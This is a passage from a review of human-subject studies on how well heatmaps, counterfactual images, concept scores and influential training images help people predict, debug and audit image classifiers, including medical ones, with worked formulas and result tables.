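If an explanation for "wren" lists the tail, eye stripe and bill, but the classifier actually relies on ivy, a reader will expect the classifier to recognise a wren on a bare fence post, and may well be wrong. Forward simulation measures how often people predict a classifier's outputs correctly. In the training trials, participants see images, explanations and the classifier's outputs. In the test trials, they predict its outputs for new images. Ideally, a control group does the same without explanations.

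Participants can predict a classifier's outputs well without learning anything about the model. If a bird classifier is right 95% of the time, an ornithologist who ignores the explanations and names each bird will match it on about 95% of the photographs. Researchers avoid this problem by using categories that participants don't know, including many images that the model gets wrong, or hiding the class names, as in HIVE, a 2022 evaluation. An explanation that stays on screen during the test can also reveal the answer.

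Colin and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid the explanations during the test. Their 1,150 online participants went through three rounds of training, each followed by a test. Different groups trained with different attribution methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The paper defines a method's usefulness as a ratio:

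utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1 means that the heatmaps taught people nothing extra.

The experiment covered three situations in which someone might want a heatmap. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, a shortcut that participants had to discover. Another sorted leaves into plant families, which untrained people can't do, so participants had to learn its visual strategy. In the last task, participants had to anticipate the classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs of two fox species.

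Heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves. People who trained without them correctly predicted about 62% of the classifier's answers, and people who trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted about 82%, for a utility of roughly 1.3. On the leaves, the best methods raised accuracy from about 75% to about 85%. On the foxes, no method clearly improved accuracy, and the Grad-CAM group did slightly worse than the control group.

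The pattern makes sense because heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which properties of those parts it uses. Highlighting the background reveals that the classifier is using a shortcut, but highlighting the face doesn't show how it distinguishes two foxes, since their faces are in much the same place.

### Does a more faithful heatmap teach people more?

Colin and colleagues also checked whether methods with better faithfulness scores were more useful. They found no clear link, and on some tasks people learned less from the methods with better scores. Faithfulness may still matter, because the methods' maps also differ in how cluttered they look, and a faithful map of scattered dots may be hard to read.

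In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could use heatmaps to judge how good a classifier is. They analysed responses from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of images in that class the network classified correctly. They also predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. Separately, the researchers scored the maps on seven mathematical metrics, three of which measured faithfulness.

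| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single photographs | Metrics on which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 |

Participants made the best estimates with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics, including two of the three for faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown Grad-CAM's advantage.

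The advantage was small, though, and on single photographs it was significant only against LIME. The experiment had no group without maps. People who got 37% of their predictions wrong did better than chance, but they might have done so by noticing which photographs looked difficult.

Kares and colleagues then tested whether a better metric score on a class went with better estimates for that class. Of 21 tests, 12 were statistically significant, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Only two metrics had significant results that all went in the expected direction, deletion and a measure of how much of the map falls inside a box around the object. With only 12 classes, these links may reflect the particular classes as much as the maps.

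*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied only the correctness of the explanations, so that a map's faithfulness could not be confused with its appearance. This required using time-series curves and a simulated AI instead of photographs and a real classifier. The 200 participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would label each one A or B. The AI used a simple rule based on a peak that the researchers had added to every A curve and a dip they had added to every B curve. The peak or dip covered 30 of each curve's 200 time points, and random peaks and dips elsewhere disguised it.

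A fully correct heatmap highlighted the stretch with the added peak or dip. For the other groups, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch, keeping its colours and smoothness the same. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heatmap stayed on screen throughout. It didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether the curve went up or down there.

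| Heatmap correctness | Average prediction accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Since guessing gives 50%, a map that was 70% correct was almost useless, and less correct maps were no worse. The comparison between maps that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. No group worked without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the poor maps misled people or just failed to help.

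The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others were close to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right, yet 40% and 37% of these participants, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

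This is the clearest evidence that a heatmap's accuracy matters to its readers. It also suggests one reason why faithfulness scores predict so little about how much a heatmap helps people. If usefulness collapses below some level of correctness, two methods that both fall below that level will be about equally useless, however much their scores differ. The level probably won't be the same for photographs. If a heatmap misses half of a bird, the reader can still see the bird, whereas an abstract curve gives no clue that the highlight is in the wrong place.

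### Counterfactual X-rays against heatmaps

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactual images with heatmaps on a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its training images of pneumonia showed opacity, a whitish haze in the lungs. The haze appears in the same part of the picture where a healthy lung would be clear, so a heatmap can look much the same for a sick patient and a healthy one.

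Each of the 118 participants saw one type of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a heatmap method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Only eight participants had any experience in health care. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual or the heatmap.

In a pilot, people tended to assume that the AI reasoned as they did. Mertes and colleagues therefore asked participants to make their own diagnosis before predicting the AI's, and told them the AI's actual answer after each prediction. They chose 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier had misdiagnosed, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the AI would agree would have got 50% of the predictions right.

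People with counterfactuals predicted the AI better than people with either kind of heatmap, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with counterfactuals did better than roughly 93% of the people with heatmaps. The people with counterfactuals were also more satisfied with the explanations, and more of them described the AI's reasoning correctly. People who saw LIME trusted the AI almost as much as people who saw counterfactuals, although they were much worse at predicting it.

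Part of this large effect comes from the design of the test. Participants could still see the counterfactuals while making their predictions, and these nearly always changed the image towards the diagnosis opposite to the AI's. If the slider makes the lungs hazier, the AI must have called them healthy. A participant who has learned that haze means pneumonia can therefore work out the AI's answer without judging how much haze the original X-ray contains. Knowing that haze matters is real understanding of this classifier, but it may not be enough to predict what the AI will do with an X-ray shown without a counterfactual. Colin and colleagues' design, with hidden explanations, would have tested that.

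The written descriptions don't have this problem, but raters may have overlooked correct observations when scoring them. Raters gave points for mentioning opacity, because opacity defined the pneumonia label in the training data. Some people with heatmaps wrote that the AI also looked at the abdomen, the spine or the armpits. Raters gave no credit for these regions, though the classifier may have used them as a shortcut.

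Mertes and colleagues point out that the result applies most clearly to classes that differ in texture. They deliberately made the changes strong enough for laypeople to notice, and they expect that experts might find such images exaggerated. Researchers still use the method as a benchmark. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares its own technique with two state-of-the-art techniques, including this one.

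### Can people read concept maps and sketches?

ConEx draws a separate heatmap for each named attribute. In their user study of it, Elisha and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts, but not whether they could predict the classifier. They showed 58 people photographs with one concept highlighted and asked which of five candidate concepts from the same class it matched. Sample images illustrated each candidate. Participants also said which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two.

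| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of different people's descriptions of the same concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 |
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 |

ACE and MCD are earlier methods that find concepts automatically but don't name them. ConEx was clearly easier to read than either, but the match scores are hard to judge in absolute terms. Participants could choose up to three of the five candidates, and choosing three at random would include the right one 60% of the time.

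The study compared ConEx only with other concept methods, so it can't show whether concept maps are better than ordinary heatmaps. A reader who recognises "yellow beak" in a photograph also can't tell from that whether the classifier would still label the image "hornbill" if the beak were hidden. In a further survey, participants gave an average rating of 8.5 out of 10 for how well ConEx's lists of concepts corresponded to their classes. This rating measures plausibility, and a high score is unsurprising because a language model proposed the concepts from general knowledge of each class.

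*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns the explanation into a line drawing. It extracts fine lines from a photograph, favouring those in regions that matter for concepts such as "jaw drop". It then adjusts the strokes until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the predicted label, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text.

Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly people could read the sketches by showing 176 participants pictures of faces, some for only 33 milliseconds, and asking which of six expressions each one conveyed. At 33 milliseconds, people named the classifier's answer more often from a sketch than from the photograph. Longer viewing raised accuracy for every format except the heatmap.

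The sketches are quick to read, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they explain the classifier. A plain outline of the facial features, which contains no information about the classifier, also beat the photograph at 33 milliseconds. The speed therefore seems to come from leaving out detail. The system also draws each sketch to look like the predicted label, so a reader who sees "surprised" in it learns the prediction but not necessarily the reasons for it. Zhang and colleagues note that their task differs from forward simulation, because participants named what the picture conveyed instead of working out what the AI would predict.

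### Colours, contours and masks

The heatmap did badly in the sketch experiment partly because Zhang and colleagues showed it without the photograph underneath. They interviewed 19 people and found that the heatmap alone meant little to participants because they couldn't see the face. Another version, made from the same importance scores, showed only the important regions of the photograph. This was more useful because participants could check whether the AI had picked out the feature they had noticed.

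In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) compared ways of drawing Grad-CAM scores. They displayed the scores as a continuous heatmap, as contour lines like those on a hiking map, or as a binary mask showing only the pixels above a threshold, and they also varied the range of scores displayed. Participants judged whether each map fitted the object in the photograph, meaning that it covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

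The drawing style changed people's judgements. People also accepted maps that spilled over an object's edges more readily than maps that covered too little of it, and they were more likely to approve of maps whose scores were nearly all high or low. Lowering a mask's threshold enlarges the highlighted area, so a designer could probably use it to make the same classifier look more attentive to the object.

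Zhao and colleagues argue that judging how well a heatmap fits the object affects people's predictions of the model's answer, although the two tasks are different. In their example, a heatmap fits a beagle well, so the reader expects the model to answer "beagle", but it answers "grass". Drawing choices may also have affected the comparisons of formats described above. Mertes and colleagues left negative scores out of their heatmaps because these had confused people in the pilot. Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's smooth colours with LIME's cut-out patches, so some of the difference between their groups may come from the display.

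Heatmaps also rely on colour, which not everybody sees in the same way. Mertes and colleagues excluded colour-blind people from their experiment because the LIME and LRP displays were not designed for them. The CUE study, *See What I Mean?* (Labarta and colleagues, 2025), examined how people with visual impairments read heatmaps. It tested 455 people on three colour schemes, including Cividis, a blue-to-yellow scheme designed for colour-blind readers. Participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but were less confident in their answers. Cividis didn't close that gap in confidence and sometimes widened it.

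## Developers looking for a flaw they have not been told about

In the husky and wolf experiment, people could discover the shortcut from heatmaps because every photograph had a background for the map to highlight. A shortcut that appears in only some images is harder to find. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays, just before a hospital starts using it. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. The researchers tested whether heatmaps, concept scores or rankings of training images would help her find the tag.

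### Planting a shortcut

To get models whose flaws were known for certain, Adebayo and colleagues altered the training images of a single class in each of three collections: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays they altered the pre-puberty class. Depending on the model, they added a tag reading "MGH", added a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as non-visible.

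The spurious score measures whether a network has learned the shortcut. It is calculated on images that lack the mark and that the network does not assign to the marked class, and it is the share of these that switch to that class when the mark is added. If 180 out of 200 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.90. A model counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the marks, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and every class. The flawed models therefore depended heavily on a mark, so an explanation that did not reveal this missed a large flaw.

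### Heatmaps with and without the tag in view

The team computed heatmaps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared pairs of maps using a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

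| Measure | Maps compared | Tag: three other methods | Tag: Guided Backpropagation | Blur: three other methods | Blur: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Flawed model on a marked image, and an ideal map of the mark alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal (high is bad) | Flawed and sound models on an unmarked image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
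| False alarm (high is bad) | Flawed and sound models on a marked image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

If the engineer looks at a tagged X-ray, the heatmap will probably highlight the tag, but it may also do so when the model ignores the tag. The sound models' heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal map of the tag alone of 0.46 to 0.61 for tagged hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dog photographs. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. The heatmaps failed on the blur even when it was in the image.

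The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of unmarked images would not alert the engineer to the flaw. Yet the flawed and sound models' maps had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. The measure needs a baseline, because two sound networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. The conclusion is still plausible, because the engineer has no sound copy of the network for comparison. Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for both models, as expected from its failure in the 2018 sanity checks.

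### Concept scores

A concept score lets the engineer check directly whether the tag matters to the pre-puberty class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the version that Adebayo and colleagues tested. The engineer collects images that contain the concept, as few as 30 in one of the paper's examples, and a set of random images. She runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, the numbers that the layer produces. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept side.

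Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, and let *h* be the function that turns them into the class score. The image's sensitivity to the concept is a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

*S*(*x*) is the rate at which the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

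Suppose a layer produces only two numbers and the vector for "ivy" is (0.6, 0.8). For four photographs of wrens, the gradients are (2, 1), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0), which give sensitivities of 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 and 0.6. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score counts only signs, so a concept that matters very slightly in every image can score 1. A meaningless set of images also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

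They also compared TCAV with heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, some of them wrong, then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the networks' actual reliance on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers who saw heatmaps correctly identified which of these mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers reported high confidence in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

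TCAV did well here partly because the researchers already had two candidate concepts to test. Candidates can also come from medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested a classifier for diabetic eye disease using the signs that doctors look for, and found that aneurysms typical of a more severe grade had a high TCAV score for mild disease. Consistent with this, the model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

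### Influential training images

The remaining format is a kind of example-based explanation that ranks training images by their effect on a prediction. Retraining the network without each image in turn would measure this effect directly, but it would take thousands of training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It starts by estimating how the network's parameters θ would change if training image *x*ᵢ had slightly more weight, ε:

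*d*θ/*d*ε = −*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the network is, and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves. Multiplying by the gradient for a test image *x*ₜ gives the change in that image's loss:

*I*(*x*ₜ, *x*ᵢ) = −∇ℓ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose a network has a single parameter, *H* is 2, and the gradients are 0.6 for the test image and 0.4 for the training image. The influence is −0.6 × 0.4 / 2 = −0.12. The negative sign means that more weight on the training image would reduce the error on the test image, so the training image was helpful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident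 without that example.

These estimates require a lot of computation for large networks and can be inaccurate. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences for the linear model instead. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the original networks.

Both formats exposed the visible shortcuts if the engineer knew what to test. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms when the team included them among the concepts, but it missed the blur even then. When the team tested only the six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the flawed and sound models' scores did not differ significantly.

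The top-ranked training images for a tagged test X-ray included more tagged ones when the model was flawed, but the engineer would have to start from a tagged X-ray to see this. A common quality check, which measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the test image's class, would have reassured her. The flawed models did better on it, presumably because the tag makes the images of its class more alike.

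### Would people release the flawed model?

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a blinded study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for release, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

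| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Flawed model, no hint | Flawed model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV was the only format that led people to reject the flawed model, and it did so only when they had the hint and the signal was visible. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the formats they tested are ineffective for finding unknown shortcuts.

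That is a fair standard for a decision about release, although the ratings also show a smaller effect. Without the hint, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model 3 and the sound model 4, while the control group rated the flawed model 4. The explanations may have made people uneasy without giving them a reason to reject the model. People shown influential training images gave a 3 in every condition, so the images didn't help them tell the two models apart.

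Only 51 of the participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The medians therefore don't show how professional developers alone would have done.

For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited only people with machine-learning experience. In one task, participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One of the models had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. For each of 12 images, participants judged which model was more likely to be right. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring a large part of an image would change a model's answer.

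Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues tested an artificial "oracle" heatmap. It highlighted images with the same correct answer in much the same pattern, so a person who noticed the pattern could answer from the map alone. Some participants saw heatmaps only while studying 32 examples, and others saw them during the test as well. Without heatmaps, people got 67.8% right when choosing between models and 56.9% right when predicting the effect of blur.

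| Heatmap | Choosing a model: examples only | Choosing a model: examples and test | Predicting blur: examples only | Predicting blur: examples and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

After Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, none of these results differed significantly from the result without heatmaps. The samples were small, with margins of error of around ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, if heatmaps made it easy to compare models, the oracle should have produced a large gain.

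The participants' descriptions of the models suggest what went wrong. In the blur task, a model that detected no bus or train in a photograph would still detect none after the photograph was blurred. Of the people without heatmaps, 83.3% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 33.3% of those with the oracle. Some people with Grad-CAM came up with elaborate theories instead, such as that the model looked for streaks of similar colour. In the other task, the oracle helped people notice the flaw. False alarms on cars or other vehicles were mentioned by 41.7% of those with the oracle, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps. But this didn't clearly improve their choices about individual images.

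### Tools that propose a suspicion

According to Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps can confirm a suspected flaw when the signal is visible, provided that the developer uses images containing the suspected mark and generates the heatmap for the class that the mark predicts. But an engineer needs help thinking of the tag in the first place, because once she suspects it, she can test for it more directly by computing the spurious score.

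One way to find such a flaw is to look in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square on the training photographs of sheep but not on those of cows. The network then mistook many sheep without a square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such a photograph because it can only highlight what is in the image, and the square was absent.

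The method scores each training image by how closely its loss gradient aligns with the test image's. It then computes how this score would change with each pixel of the training image. The red square stood out in the resulting heatmap. The engineer would no longer need to choose a tagged test image, but she would need the training data and would still have to recognise the highlighted square as a problem.

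In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) automatically search a trained network for shortcuts. They use a held-out set of images with class labels but no labels for possible shortcuts. The example below applies the method's four steps to a network that separates waterbirds from landbirds.

1. **Find the concepts.** The method collects the photographs that the network calls waterbirds, cuts them into patches and records the activations *A* for each patch. It then approximates *A* as *UW*ᵀ, where neither *U* nor *W* contains negative numbers. Each of the ten columns of *W* is a concept, such as "sea" or "bill", and *U* records how much of each concept a patch contains.
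2. **Find the mistakes.** The method picks out the waterbirds that the network missed and the landbirds that it called waterbirds.
3. **Nudge each mistake towards the right answer.** For an image with activations *a* and loss *L*, the method computes *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*, where *d* is the size of the step. The network itself stays the same. The method then checks which concepts are present in *a* and which in *a*′.
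4. **Score the concepts.** For each concept, the method takes the share of missed waterbirds in which the concept is present after the nudge, minus the share before. For false waterbirds, it subtracts in the opposite order. The bias score is the average of the two differences.

A waterbird that the network misses still has its bill and feet, so the network probably missed it because the background has no water. A landbird misclassified as a waterbird probably has water behind it.

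Suppose the network missed 40 waterbirds, and "sea" is present in 4 of them before the nudge and 36 after it, a difference of 32/40, or 0.8. Among 20 false waterbirds, "sea" is present in 18 before and 4 after, a difference of 0.7. The bias score for "sea" is the average of the two differences, 0.75. If "bill" goes from 30 to 36 of the missed waterbirds and from 8 to 6 of the false ones, its score is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

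The test used Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The method flagged about four concepts per network, and the patches that best represented them were, on average, more than 80% background. A developer can look through four sets of patches much faster than hundreds of heatmaps.

Vitry and colleagues then removed the flagged concepts from the activations. This raised accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% in the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately. When they removed the same number of random concepts instead, accuracy in that group was 43.7%.

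On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the planted shortcut was gender. Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. But the concepts matched gender only weakly and seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. The researchers suspect that cutting faces into patches breaks up attributes like gender that are spread over the whole face.

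The method also depends on the model making mistakes. If the held-out X-rays carry the hospital tag as reliably as the training X-rays do, the model will make few errors that reveal its reliance on the tag. The method can also raise false alarms. In networks trained on coloured digits without a shortcut, no concept scored above 0.7, but some may have scored above the threshold of 0.55.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a different warning sign that doesn't require the network to make mistakes. They look for concepts that are strongly connected to a class inside the network but rarely appear with it in photographs from several collections. In one network, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had found by human inspection. The result also depends on the choice of photographs, because if every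 available pre-puberty X-ray has the tag, this rule would classify the tag as genuine evidence.

Both methods identify possible flaws without a hint about what to look for, which the formats in the 2022 experiment could not do. Neither paper tested whether engineers shown these possible flaws would reject a flawed model. Both methods also need access to the network's internal numbers, which outside auditors often lack.

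A developer can also look for possible flaws by hand. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) describes an augmented-reality headset display that overlays live heatmaps on real objects, so the wearer can cover or move an object and see how the model responds. People with a background in AI preferred this to their usual tools but found it more mentally demanding. Their preference doesn't show that they would find more flaws with it.

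### Removing the bad concepts

Some models display all their concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts, then computes the class from those scores alone. PIP-Net, a prototype model, works similarly but uses learned image patches instead of named concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove irrelevant concepts from both kinds of model. For PIP-Net, which learned 100 to 200 concepts, participants saw the ten patches that best represented each one. For the bottleneck model, they saw a list of roughly 10 to 30 names, such as "forest" and "olive crown".

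The researchers applied each person's choices in three ways. They deleted the concepts and changed nothing else, deleted them and retrained the model on the same data, or used their own retraining method, CBDebug. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift, another collection with a known shortcut:

| | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
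| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Bottleneck model, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Bottleneck model, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net a little but made the bottleneck model worse, probably because its list of concepts was short and few useful ones remained. Ordinary retraining allowed the shortcut to return through a different concept. After people removed "forest" and "tree" from the evidence for landbirds, the retrained model started using "bamboo".

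CBDebug uses people's choices to change the training data. It measures how strongly each training image shows the removed concepts, then gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. To calculate the weights, it shuffles the class labels to break the link between label and background, then trains a small classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs from real ones. If the classifier gives a pair a probability *p* of being shuffled, the image's weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4 and 0.2 gives 0.25. CBDebug also adds pieces of the removed concepts to images that follow the pattern, such as bamboo to a picture of a waterbird at sea, without changing the label.

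The gains are promising, but the bottleneck model's results on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Participants also knew they were looking for irrelevant concepts, so they were closer to the group given the hint in the 2022 study. Enouen and Galhotra measured how well the edited models performed and had no comparison group searching for the same flaws with heatmaps.

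Human judgement may not be necessary for concepts this obvious. When a language model chose which concepts to remove from the bottleneck model, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, close to the results with people. Concepts that are misleading for one class but valid for another are harder to handle, because CBDebug treats a removed concept as irrelevant to every class. Aneurysms, for example, misled Kim and colleagues' eye-disease classifier about mild disease, but they are real evidence of a more severe grade.

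## Auditors examining medical image classifiers from outside

A developer who finds a shortcut can retrain the network, but an auditor has to convince other people, such as a regulator, a hospital or the company that sells the classifier. One suspicious image won't convince them. The auditor needs a pattern that holds across many images, stated precisely enough for others to test, for example "pinker skin makes this classifier less likely to report melanoma".

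What an auditor can find depends on her access. With outputs only, she can submit images and read the scores. With the weights (the network's internal numbers), she can also compute gradients, which most attribution and concept methods need. With the training data, she can look for the source of a shortcut or train a second model for comparison.

Outside auditors may need some luck to get a classifier's weights. For *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), an audit of skin-cancer classifiers, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked the developers of several prominent systems for the weights, and some refused. Two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), included the whole network in the download, so the team unzipped the Android files and extracted it.

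### How a generator makes counterfactual images

The team also audited three academic models: DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known 2017 classifier; ModelDerm 2018, whose later version has European approval; and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. All five models had to distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes such as moles. Some images were ordinary clinical photographs, and others were dermoscopic, meaning taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

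DeGrave and colleagues first tried three kinds of heatmap and learned only that the classifier might be using the lesion. They turned to counterfactual images because a heatmap can't distinguish between a lesion's colour, texture and pigment pattern, which all occupy the same place.

A generator *G* takes an image *x* and a target *c*, a whole number from 0 to 9. Each number stands for a tenth of the classifier's score range, and the target score is *c*/10 + 0.05. Training rewards the generator for meeting three goals:

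- **Realism.** A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator tries to fool it.
- **The right prediction.** The classifier's score for *G*(*x*, *c*) should be close to the target.
- **Reversibility.** Converting the altered image back to the original's score range should restore the original: *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*′), *c*) ≈ *x*.

Suppose the classifier gives a mole a melanoma score of 0.32, which falls in range 3. For target 9, the generator should produce a realistic lesion that scores about 0.95. If it then receives that lesion with target 3, it should produce something close to the original mole. This requirement discourages it from substituting a different lesion. DeGrave and colleagues reduced the requirement's weight from 100 to 3 because they wanted changes large enough for people to see. The auditor therefore partly determines how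 much the pictures differ.

### Changes that come from the generator

In an earlier version of this technique, the discriminator compared each generated "melanoma" with real images that the classifier scored as melanomas. The generator could then do better by copying any feature common in those images, whether or not the classifier used it.

To demonstrate the problem, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without a red dot, then added one to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The earlier version changed the dot along with the lesion, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the dot. In their own version, the discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind, and the generator did not change the dot.

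As a further safeguard, they generated a benign and a malignant version of each image and compared the two with each other. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't show up as a difference.

A generator can also fail to show features that the classifier uses. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to exaggerate findings in chest X-rays. They scored the overlap between the altered area and the marked finding from 0 to 1. Their best score for an enlarged heart was 0.36, but the scores for small lung nodules were close to zero. They suspect that the autoencoder rebuilds small details too poorly. If an auditor used such a generator and saw no nodules in the counterfactuals, they could conclude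 little about whether the classifier uses nodules.

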